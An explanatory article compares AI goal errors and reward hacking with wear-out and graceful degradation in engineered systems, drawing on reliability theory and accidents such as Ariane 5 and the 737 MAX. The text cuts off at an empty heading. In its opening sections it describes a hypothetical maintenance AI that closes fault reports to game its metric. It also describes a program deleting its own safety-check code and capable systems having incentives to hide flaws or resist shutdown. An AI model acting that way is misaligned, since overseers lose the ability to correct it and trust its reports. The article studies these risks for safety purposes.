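# Goal errors that worsen with optimization power, compared with wear-out and gradual degradation

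## Two kinds of error and why AI researchers compare them

In AI safety, a goal error is a difference between what a system's designers want and the measurable target they give it. Wear-out is the failure of a part through damage that builds up with use or age. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have asked since at least 2014 how to keep a system correctable when its designers got the goal wrong. Engineers have long experience keeping machines safe as their parts wear, so their practice is an obvious place to look for help.

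A pump in a waterworks delivers a little less water each month as its impeller erodes. The operators see the flow fall, plan for it, and replace the impeller before the shortfall matters.

An AI system that runs maintenance at the same waterworks is instructed to keep the number of reported faults as low as possible. At first it can only schedule inspections and order parts, so it lowers the count by preventing faults, and it does that well. Later the operators install a more capable version and connect it to the reporting software. It can now close reports before anyone reads them, which lowers the count faster than any repair. The count drops to zero while the pumps keep failing. No part of the AI system has worn out, and its instruction is the same one that worked the year before, so the harm comes from its new ability to close reports.

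This example is invented, but the alignment literature contains similar ones. *Context disaster*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, describes a program with a block of code that detects dangerous reasoning, halts the program and reports the problem to the programmers. The block works in every test, but a more advanced version of the program works out that running the block can only lower its score, and deletes it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the general argument that a system is less likely to achieve its current goal if someone changes that goal, so it can have an incentive to hide whatever would prompt the change. Both are arguments about what a capable system would have reason to do, not reports of a system doing it.

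### The basic terms

The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not they can write it down. At the waterworks it is something like a reliable supply at reasonable cost. A computer can seldom score this directly, so designers use a proxy objective, a measurable goal or reward that stands in for it. Some write the proxy by hand, as with the fault count. Others fit a model to human judgements. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that these judgements may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context.

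The goal error, also called misspecification, is the difference between the proxy and the true objective. Not every numerical difference matters. If a proxy gives every plan ten extra points, the best plan still ranks first. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to rank the options in the same order as the true objective. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* instead tests whether the proxy greatly overstates the reward for any action. A large but uniform overstatement would meet that test and do no harm, so the ranking definition fits this subject better.

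*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) credits a formal version of this idea to Skalse and colleagues. A proxy is hackable if one policy, or rule for choosing actions, scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true objective. At the waterworks, one policy repairs the pumps and leaves three fault reports a month, while another closes every report and leaves none. Because both policies exist, the fault count is hackable from the day the operators choose it. As long as the system has no access to the reporting software, it cannot follow the second policy, and the error does no harm.

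Optimization power is a system's ability to find and bring about outcomes that score well on its objective. It grows when developers train the system longer against the score, let it choose among more candidate plans, or give it more ways to act. Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy objective in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that collects its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level. It also describes a language model that writes long explanations because the model scoring it associates length with quality.

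Overoptimization is the range in which further gains on the proxy lower performance on the true objective. $J(\pi)$ denotes how well a policy $\pi$ does on the true objective, and $\hat J(\pi)$ how well it does on the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a step from one policy to the next at which $\hat J$ rises and $J$ falls as the sign of overoptimization.

Reward hacking also includes cases where a system exploits its proxy from the start, or raises its score while the quality of its work stays the same.

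The same paper separates the error that exists at the start from its later growth. The gap is $g(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)$, and if $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, the growth is $g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)$. In an invented example, a policy starts at 60 on the proxy and 55 on the true objective, and after training it scores 90 and 40. The gap grows from 5 to 50, so optimization has added 45. The subtraction makes sense only if both scores share a scale, and it doesn't show which score moved, so a careful evaluator reports both. When a pump wears out, the flow meter reading and the flow of water in the pipe fall together, so operators can use the reading as a warning. In the invented example, the proxy score improves while the score on the true objective gets worse.

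Some errors in a proxy are much milder. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts proxy errors by their effect on learning. If the proxy scores a bad answer above the best one, maximizing the proxy can lead to reward hacking. If it scores the bad answer above the system's starting average but below the best answer, the system may linger near the bad answer and improve more slowly. As the title indicates, some errors even help. So the claim that goal errors grow with optimization power does not hold for every error, and anyone making it needs to explain which ones grow.

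A system can also acquire a wrong goal during training. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a trained system, once in use, pursues a different goal from the one its training reward encoded. This can happen even if the designers specified the reward correctly.

### Troubles that are not goal errors

Lack of skill, hardware faults, and the gradual loss of accuracy when data change can each look like a goal error to an outside observer.

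A system that lacks skill has the right goal but pursues it badly. The waterworks system, for example, may misjudge which bearing will fail next. Faults then occur, reports come in, the score drops, and further training pushes the system toward better predictions. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, discussed such accidents in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). He argued that they are more likely to be self-limiting, because false beliefs make plans ineffective. On his account, a mismatched goal has no such limit, because the system's objective does not penalize the mismatch and the system can pursue that objective as resourcefully as ever. In the waterworks, closing reports raises the score, so training strengthens the habit, and an accurate understanding of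 the reporting software makes the system better at closing them.

The tendency Soares described has exceptions. One false belief can kill people even when the system is otherwise competent, as with an autopilot. The distinction is still useful in practice because we can test for it by asking what happens to an error as the system becomes more skilled. A more skilled system makes fewer mistakes in predicting bearing failures but suppresses reports more thoroughly.

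An AI system's hardware can wear out or break, as when a sensor fails or a memory chip corrupts a number. The machine then departs from its program, and a technician can restore it by replacing the part. A machine with the wrong goal follows its program exactly, so replacing hardware does not help, and a spare computer running the same software pursues the same wrong goal.

Drift, the slow loss of accuracy as data change, resembles wear most closely. Suppose engineers train a fault predictor on last year's vibration readings and the waterworks then switches to a different lubricant. The predictor gets a little worse, someone compares its forecasts with what happened, and the engineers retrain it on new readings. A goal error is there on the first day, without any change in the world. But a reward model fitted to human judgements is also a predictor, and if it drifts, the drift becomes a goal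 error for any system trained against it.

### Error tolerance in the 2014 agenda

MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), contains an early statement of the idea that AI designs should tolerate their makers' mistakes. It divides the work on smarter-than-human systems into three parts. Highly reliable agent design is about building systems that pursue the goals they have, even in situations their programmers never imagined. Value specification is about choosing those goals. Error-tolerant design is about building systems that cooperate with their programmers as the programmers improve them, "given that mistakes in early AI systems are inevitable."

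The agenda needs error tolerance because Soares and Fallenstein did not expect programmers to specify the right goal on the first attempt. If programmers could do that, reliability would be enough. Soares and Fallenstein thought it implausible, if not impossible, to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks, and they expected learned goals to go wrong too. In one of their examples, a training set labels many observations of happy people as good and many of needless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits those labels may be that people value human-shaped things that mimic happiness, and a system trained on them might build simple animatronic figures. Reliability would not correct this error, because a reliable agent with that goal would still build the figures.

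Soares and Fallenstein wanted an error-tolerant system to stay open to correction even when it could prevent correction. Developers in 2014 could correct an AI system by shutting it down and editing its code, but a much more capable system might acquire other hardware, alter its own software or create further agents. The system should also have no incentive to escape, manipulate or deceive, which is a stronger requirement than that its attempts fail. Soares and Fallenstein therefore rejected simply penalizing deception, because the system would still gain by resisting correction and would look for ways to do so that fell outside the penalty's definition. They wanted agents that reason as though they were incomplete and "potentially flawed in dangerous ways." They also considered giving agents an incentive to have little impact on the world, but found "low impact" hard to define.

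Openness to correction is called corrigibility. A companion paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), sets out its requirements. One is that a system should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage. The waterworks maintenance system that closes fault reports does the reverse. Researchers are still looking for designs that meet these requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation*, for example, offers a method for building a corrigible version of nearly any goal.

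Fail-safe engineering is a natural model for error-tolerant AI. When a fail-safe device fails, it ends up in a harmless state. On a train with air brakes, pressure in the brake pipe keeps the brakes off, so if the pipe bursts, the pressure drops and the brakes come on. The designer did not need to prevent every burst or predict where it would occur. MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* describes the wider practice, in which engineers choose materials with a margin for error, add escape systems in case a rocket fails anyway, and set up early warnings for the operators. Designers of error-tolerant AI also assume that something will go wrong, and they try to keep the damage small and fixable.

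The model has a weak point, though, because a burst pipe does not work against the brake, whereas a system that maximizes a mistaken objective might. Such a system usually scores higher if it keeps running, so plans that disable the brake may rank well among those it can find. Soares and colleagues observed that simple agents are easy to shut down with a button, and that shutdown becomes a problem only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider interfering with the button. A safety device could therefore pass all its tests on a weak system and fail on a strong one. Their argument uses the theory of agents that maximize expected utility, and how well that theory describes a trained neural network is a separate question.

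In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein assume that mistakes are inevitable and require that they stay short of catastrophe. They do not contrast these mistakes with wear-out, and they mention neither worn parts nor graceful degradation, the property of losing performance only in rough proportion to the damage. Soares came closer to the contrast in his 2017 talk, where he compared AI systems to rockets and said that greater capability makes it easier for small defects to cause large problems.

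In *Robustness to scale*, Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, asked that a design be robust, "or at least fail gracefully", when its capabilities change. He thought designers could hope at best for a graceful failure when a system loses capability, but when a system gains capability, he wanted its safety not to depend on it being too weak to find a disastrous way of doing its task. Most of what engineers know about graceful failure comes from machines that lose capability, like a worn pump, whereas the system that learned to close fault reports was gaining it.

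Alignment researchers disagree about how much can be concluded from the contrast. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that approximately good behavior can make relatively weak AI systems more useful than they had expected, but doubt that the result would be good if a superintelligence pushed hard in the same direction. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes the concern seriously but finds it less worrying than they do, especially for systems of intermediate capability. Part of the disagreement is about AI, but the rest can be settled only by examining machines that fail gracefully, to learn which properties make a worn part tolerable and whether an error in the goal shares them.

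## Wear-out and graceful degradation in physical systems

People often merge two meanings of wear-out. One is that a single part performs worse with use, as when the impeller in the waterworks pump erodes and the flow drops. The other is that a population of parts fails more often as it ages. If a city owns a thousand identical pumps, those that have run for eight years may break down more often than those that have run for two.

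An eroding impeller loses performance and becomes likelier to fail, but either effect can occur alone. A lamp filament thins as it burns, so old lamps fail more often than new ones, but each lamp gives nearly full light until its filament snaps. A filter that clogs during the week and is cleaned every Sunday loses performance steadily between cleanings, but it may be no likelier to break in its fifth year than in its first. Operators can measure falling performance on an individual unit. A failure rate that rises with age helps them decide when to replace units, but not predict which unit will fail next.

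Both senses apply only to a part that once met a standard. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines quality as conformance to requirements at the start of use, and reliability as quality over time. This definition assumes that the specification adequately captures customers' requirements. A system with a goal error lacks such a specification from the start.

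### Failure rates and age

The hazard rate, $h(t)$, is the rate at which units fail at age $t$, counting only those that have survived that long. NIST describes the usual plot of hazard rate against age as bathtub-shaped. The rate starts high and falls over several weeks or months as the defective units fail. It stays roughly level for most of the product's life, then rises as materials wear out.

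Engineers often model each stretch of the bathtub with a Weibull distribution, whose hazard rate is

$$h(t) = \frac{k}{\lambda}\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{k-1}$$

The scale $\lambda$ is a time, and the shape $k$ determines whether the hazard, or failure rate, rises or falls with age. According to Minitab's *Weibull distribution in reliability analysis*, a guide from a statistics software company, a shape below 1 gives a falling failure rate and a shape of 1 gives a constant one. Above 1 the failure rate rises, which is wear-out in the population sense. The probability that a unit survives to age $t$ is $e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$.

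Suppose a type of pump has $k = 3$ and $\lambda = 10{,}000$ hours.

| Age in hours | Pumps still working | Chance that a working pump fails in the next 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.03% |
| 5,000 | 88% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 3% |

With $k = 3$ the hazard grows with the square of age, so it is a hundred times higher at 10,000 hours than at 1,000. The table would be the same whether each pump lost flow for months before failing or ran perfectly until its shaft snapped.

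Sources disagree about how many real products follow the bathtub curve. NIST reports that engineers have repeatedly found the shape in a wide variety of mechanical and electronic products. Zabawski (2018), in *Failure probability curves*, calls its occurrence unlikely and describes it as an aggregate of three other curves. He cites the United Airlines engineers Stan Nowlan and Howard Heap, who in 1978 identified six patterns of failure with age, including the bathtub. In the airline's data, only 4 percent of the items followed the bathtub, and 89 percent had no wear-out zone.

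Those percentages describe one airline's aircraft and may not apply to other machines, but they have a general explanation. Simple items such as tires and brake pads tend to have one dominant way of failing, so their failures cluster around a certain age. A jet engine can fail in dozens of ways, each with its own typical age, so its failures are more spread out. The airline followed 50 newly installed engines for 2,000 hours. Of these, 21 failed, and their ages at failure did not cluster around the average of 861 hours. Predictable wear-out therefore occurs mostly in simple parts and in single failure mechanisms within complex ones.

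### Margins, inspection, replacement and redundancy

Where wear is predictable, engineers can allow for it. If a town needs 100 liters of water a second and a new pump delivers 120 but loses 2 a year, the pump will meet that need for ten years. Engineers estimate such rates faster by running parts hotter or harder than normal and scaling the results back to ordinary use. In an example from NIST, raising the temperature from 25°C to 125°C makes one kind of chemical failure happen 133 times sooner. The method works only if the extra stress speeds up the same failures that ordinary use would cause.

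Inspection relies on the time between the first detectable sign of damage and failure. Mechanics measure the tread on an aircraft tire and remove the tire when the tread reaches a set depth, before wear reaches the carcass underneath. For a crack, they need to know how fast it grows. If a crack takes 6,000 flights to go from visible to dangerous, an inspection every 2,000 flights gives three chances to find it. If an inspector has a 90% chance of finding the crack each time and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it all three times is one in a thousand. The misses may not be independent, because a crack hidden by a bracket at one inspection will probably still be hidden at the next.

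Replacing parts by age works even without visible signs of wear, as long as the population's hazard rises with age. The pumps in the table last 8,930 hours on average if they run until they break. If the operators replace every pump at 3,000 hours, fewer than 3 percent fail before then, and the city sees about one failure per 112,000 hours of pumping, but it must buy three times as many pumps. With $k = 1$, the same policy would not reduce failures, because a new pump would be as likely to fail as the old one. With $k$ below 1, it would increase failures, because a new pump would be more likely to fail than the one it replaced.

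Redundancy means having more units than the job requires. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces its modern form to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 proposed giving the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. Suppose a controller has three sensors, needs any two of them, and each fails during a mission with probability 0.01. The controller goes down if exactly two sensors fail or if all three do:

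$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 = 0.000298$$

That is about 0.0003, roughly 34 times lower than for a single sensor. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. A shared cause can make that assumption false, as when volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 in 1982.

The system also needs a comparator to check the three sensors' readings against each other. If the comparator fails with probability 0.001, the total failure probability rises to about 0.0013, and most of that risk comes from the comparator, which has no backup. Downer argues that this problem is hard to avoid, because a second comparator would require another device to choose between the two.

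He also explains why the independence assumption matters so much in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that an airliner's safety-critical parts fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, far more hours than anyone could observe in a laboratory. Manufacturers can arrive at such figures on paper by multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant parts. If the parts are not independent, the true failure rate may be much higher, and ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it.

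### What degrades gracefully

A system degrades gracefully if, as its parts wear or break, its loss of performance stays limited and roughly proportional to the damage, so that people can keep using it and repair it. The parts need not fail gradually. When one of a hundred lamps in a hall suddenly goes out, the hall loses only one percent of its light. Conversely, a part that wears slowly can make a system fail suddenly. A car's timing belt deteriorates over years, but when it slips, the pistons in some engines hit the valves and wreck the engine within seconds.

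Engineers distinguish graceful degradation from two other properties that limit the harm from a fault. A fault-tolerant system maintains full service. If a waterworks runs four pumps and keeps a fifth in reserve, the reserve starts when one of the four breaks, and customers notice nothing. Without the fifth pump, the system degrades gracefully, and the town gets three-quarters of its water. A fail-safe system stops altogether, like a train whose air brakes come on when a pipe bursts.

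Fault tolerance can conceal damage, because customers who still get full water pressure have no reason to report a broken pump. A fail-safe design works only if the system can stop safely, as a train can but an aircraft in flight cannot. Whether degradation counts as graceful depends on which service the engineers measure and over what range. For example, three pumps out of four may supply every kitchen in town but leave too little pressure for the fire hydrants.

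For a system to degrade gracefully over a given range of damage, engineers generally rely on four conditions:

1. The loss of performance stays roughly in proportion to the damage.
2. A detectable warning comes well before any severe loss.
3. The failures of different parts are independent.
4. A damaged part does not gain power to do harm.

A system can sometimes degrade gracefully without one of these conditions if the others are strong enough. The hall needs no warning before a lamp fails, because one lamp matters little and its failure does not put out the rest. A worn pump meets the last condition because erosion leaves it less able to move water.

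### Parts that fail suddenly

In metal fatigue, a part's loss of function is not proportional to its damage. Repeated loading starts a small crack and lengthens it a little with each cycle, while the part continues to carry its load. The crack usually grows faster as it gets longer, until the remaining metal cannot hold the load and the part breaks.

On November 4, 2025, the left engine of UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 cargo plane, separated from the wing just after takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, along with its pylon, the structure that attaches the engine to the wing. The crash killed 15 people, 12 of them on the ground. Ryan reports in *NTSB Issues Update on UPS MD-11 Investigation* that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found a bearing in the pylon's rear mount broken in two. Fatigue accounted for about 75 percent of the fracture surface, and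 overstress for the rest. The flight recorder showed normal performance until about 20 seconds before its data ended, so the crew could not have detected the crack beforehand from the engine instruments.

The bearing showed a warning sign that only a mechanic would see. Austrian Wings' *Absturz der MD-11F von UPS* (2026) quotes the NTSB's account of a letter that Boeing, the company responsible for the MD-11, sent to operators in 2011. Boeing described four earlier failures of the same kind of bearing on three aircraft. In each, the outer ring had split and its pieces had slid out past the surrounding metal into view. A visual inspection, normally every 60 months, would cover the part. Boeing also concluded that the failures did not affect flight safety. It recommended a redesigned bearing as a replacement but did not rule out fitting the old type again.

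Investigators knew of ten earlier fractures by the time of an NTSB hearing in May 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing-maintained plane flaw found 10 other times, NTSB finds*. After the crash, UPS checked the rest of its MD-11s and found three more bearings out of place. Only four of the ten fractures had been reported to the FAA. An FAA manager testified that four reports in 14 years would not prompt a study of the trend, since Boeing aircraft have more than 20,000 service disruptions a year.

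The bearing's official classification also weakened the warning. AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976*, by a safety engineer who has worked at Boeing, explains that the bearing was classed as secondary structure, meaning that its failure supposedly could not be catastrophic, and that mechanics tend to inspect such parts less often. UPS never required the more detailed bearing inspections. In *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, Funk (2026) reports that UPS attributes this to Boeing's statement that a failure would not endanger the flight. Boeing has acknowledged misjudging the risk.

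A detectable sign therefore protects a system only if someone looks for it and understands how serious it is. The earlier fractures probably made the danger harder to recognize. Aircraft had come through them safely, which seemed to show that the mount could tolerate a broken bearing, but showed only that it had done so on those occasions.

Brittle materials may fail without warning. A steel bracket usually bends before it breaks, but glass and ceramic barely deform before they fracture. The cause may be a flaw left by manufacturing, so the part can fail without any wear. Strength is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the flaw's length, so a flaw four times as long halves the stress the part can bear. Engineers therefore use generous margins, load each part beyond its working stress before it enters service, and discard those that break. Computer chips have a slower version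 of the same problem. Under ordinary voltage, defects build up in a transistor's thin insulating layer until they form a conducting path and the insulation breaks down.

Redundancy also fails when a standby unit has broken without anyone noticing. Downer gives the example of the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had a main slide and a reserve slide. In 1995 the FAA objected that the reserve slide could fail undetected, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods. In the three-sensor controller, if one sensor is already dead at the start, both of the others must survive. The chance that the controller fails then rises from 0.0003 to about 0.02, which is higher than if it used a single working sensor.

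The remedy is to test the idle unit often enough. If a standby pump fails while idle about once in 10,000 hours, and operators test it every 1,000 hours and repair it if it has failed, it will be out of order about 5 percent of the time. Testing every 100 hours reduces that to about half a percent.

A broken part can do more harm than the loss of its own function. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded in flight. The two wing engines still gave ample thrust, but fragments of the tail engine cut all three hydraulic systems, which the crew normally used to steer. Downer notes that the manufacturer had designed the aircraft to resist such fragments, and that the industry had considered a triple hydraulic failure impossible. The crew regained some control by varying the thrust of the remaining engines and saved some of the passengers.

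This accident is a real but limited exception to the rule that a damaged part does not gain power to do harm. The energy in the fragments came from the spinning rotor, whose mass and speed set a ceiling on it that engineers could calculate before the aircraft flew. They could use that figure to decide how strong to make the shielding and how far apart to run the hydraulic lines, although the protection they chose for the DC-10 fell short.

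## Design faults that appear under more demanding conditions

Replacing a worn-out impeller with an identical new one gets a pump working again, but if the impeller is the wrong shape for the pump, an identical replacement will cause the same problem. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, calls the first kind of failure a random hardware failure and the second a systematic failure.

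The standard defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from "one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware." Electropedia, the online dictionary of the standard's publisher, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" (*systematic failure*, 2014). Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or another relevant factor can eliminate it.

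Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, objects to the definitions because a few stray photons can corrupt a bit of memory at random, which nobody would normally call degradation. She also asks how documentation could eliminate a failure. One answer is that documentation can cause failures. If a manual overstates the pressure a pump can take, operators who follow it will burst the pump, and correcting the manual prevents the next burst.

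The standard's notes classify every failure as either random, which can happen only in hardware, or systematic, which can happen in hardware or software. Every software failure is therefore systematic, because a program has no material to wear out. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, call software "pure design". If a program fails on a particular input, it will fail every time it gets that input with the same stored values and timing, until someone corrects the program.

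It doesn't follow that anyone can predict when the failure will come. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects the argument that statistics have no place in the study of software failures, because the inputs may arrive at random even if the program's response to each one is fixed. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe this with three terms. The demand space is the set of all situations the program might have to handle. The failure set, $D_F$, contains the situations it handles wrongly. The demand profile gives the probability $p(d)$ that the next situation will be $d$. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

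$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{d \in D_F} p(d)$$

Suppose a valve controller mishandles any pressure above 12 bar. In a flat town, the pressure goes that high once in 10,000 readings. The operators install the same controller in a hill town, where the pressure goes that high once in ten readings. The probability of failure rises a thousandfold, although the program and the inputs it fails on are the same.

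A program can also cause an accident by following its specification exactly, if the specification is wrong. For this reason, Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, distinguishes reliability from safety. A reliable component does what its specification requires, whereas safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and surroundings. She notes that serious accidents have happened while every component worked as specified, and that the two aims sometimes conflict. A lock that always holds a fire door shut is reliable but unsafe for the people inside, and a stronger lock would be more reliable without being safe.

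Leveson gives the example of a silo elevator from the early American missile program. Its designers chose counterweights for raising a fueled missile to the surface, but did not consider that the elevator would have to lower the missile again if the crew did not fire it. The first time the elevator was used with a fueled missile, the drive held until the last five feet of the descent. Then the missile dropped and destroyed the silo.

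### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on June 4, 1996, about 39 seconds after its ignition sequence began. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, ran almost the same software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a routine that served no purpose in flight.

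The routine aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it because they wanted the two rockets to have common software.

The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the value stayed within that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the value passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The code had no protection against this, so the unit's computer reported an error and shut down.

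The rocket carried a backup unit with identical hardware and software. It sensed the same motion and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier, so the main computer could not switch to it. The computer treated diagnostic data from the primary unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

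Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables at risk, of which they protected four. They judged that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, and left them unprotected partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. That judgment was wrong for horizontal velocity on Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Simulations of the complete flight used software models in place of the real units. The Inquiry Board concluded that including the real units could have revealed the fault.

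The processor shut down because the specification required it to stop after any such error. Engineers on the program had chosen this rule because they were planning for random hardware failures, which a backup can handle. The Board criticized this "bias towards the mitigation of random failure." It thought the units could have kept sending their best estimates, since their hardware was healthy. Because of the shutdown rule, a calculation error in an unneeded routine led to the loss of the rocket.

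Ariane 4's flights gave no warning of the kind a worn pump gives. The unit's performance would not have declined from flight to flight, because a value just below the limit converted correctly and one just above it stopped the computer. Littlewood and Strigini point out more generally that engineers can rarely infer from a digital system's trouble-free use in one setting that it will behave acceptably in a similar one.

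### The Boeing 737 MAX

Ariane 5 ran unchanged software under harder conditions, while the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX also gave a piece of software more power. That software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft meets the air at too steep an angle. A vane called an angle-of-attack sensor measures that angle.

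The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how Boeing expanded MCAS. MCAS originally operated only at higher speeds, in conditions airliners do not normally meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The expanded system still took its reading from one sensor. An earlier version that Boeing put on a military tanker used at least two sensors, made only one movement per activation and had limited power, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

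A false reading from the single sensor could now move the stabilizer more than four times as far as before, and MCAS could activate repeatedly. Repeated MCAS commands put Lion Air Flight 610 into a dive before it crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and did the same to Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, states that on the Ethiopian flight the left sensor showed 74.5 degrees and the right one 15.3, and that the flight recorder registered four automatic nose-down commands.

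The crew on the Lion Air plane's previous flight encountered the same fault, but they switched off the electric stabilizer trim and landed safely. The outcome depended on what the pilots recognized and how quickly, and Boeing's safety analysis had relied on assumptions about both.

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS movement as "Major", which did not require a more rigorous analysis, according to the Indonesian conclusions that AirInsight quotes. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing therefore did not try the full 2.5-degree movement at low speed in a flight simulator, and that using one sensor met all certification requirements. CBS News reports that one Boeing employee questioned the single sensor during development and another asked about repeated activations. Boeing did not update some of the certification papers to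 describe the wider role of MCAS.

The FAA's later review (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the authority of MCAS over the stabilizer as three separate safety issues. Reliance on one sensor was a weakness in the 0.6-degree version too, but the damage it could do depended on how far and how often the software could move the stabilizer.

### Separately written programs

The two units on Ariane 5 failed together because they ran the same code. An obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs to the same specification and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. Its high cost long confined it mostly to safety-critical work, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new interest now that language models can write programs cheaply.

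The method works best if independently written programs also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had checked extensively.

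Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than the average. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million cases, and one Irvine program also failed on all 323. If their failures had been independent, the two would have been expected to fail together less than once. Running both in the hope that at least one would be right would have been no better than running the Virginia program alone. A comparator might still have caught some of these failures, because Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same case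 with different wrong results.

Roughly half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. Several programmers, for instance, checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson attribute such mistakes to misunderstandings of geometry and of computer arithmetic, not to the specification.

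Programs can fail together without containing the same mistake if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, each program has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input, and none fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they fail together on one in 10,000.

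Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded that the reliability of N-version programming may be lower than the theory predicts, not that the method is useless. Supporters of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment could justify the assumption that the versions fail independently at the extreme reliability some life-critical systems require.

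### What a shared cause does to redundancy

A common-cause failure is the failure of several redundant units for one shared reason. Engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. If each unit fails on a demand with probability $p$, the model assigns a fraction $\beta$ of that probability to causes that disable all the units together, and the rest to causes that affect one unit at a time. For two units, either of which could do the job alone, the probability that both fail is approximately

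$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With $p = 0.001$, the model gives these numbers of system failures per million demands:

| Shared fraction $\beta$ | One unit | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 101 | 100 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If each unit fails one time in a thousand, adding a second makes total failure a thousand times rarer when their failures are independent, but only about ten times rarer when they share a tenth of their failures. In the second case, a third unit adds almost nothing. For the overflow on Ariane 5, the shared fraction, $\beta$, was 1, so the backup unit gave no protection.

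Separate teams can lower $\beta$ for coding mistakes, but an error in their shared specification reaches every version. The waterworks' instruction to minimize reported faults is such an error. If the operators bought a second maintenance system from another company and gave it the same instruction, both systems could close the reports, and a comparator would detect no disagreement.

### Faults that conditions trigger and faults that a search finds

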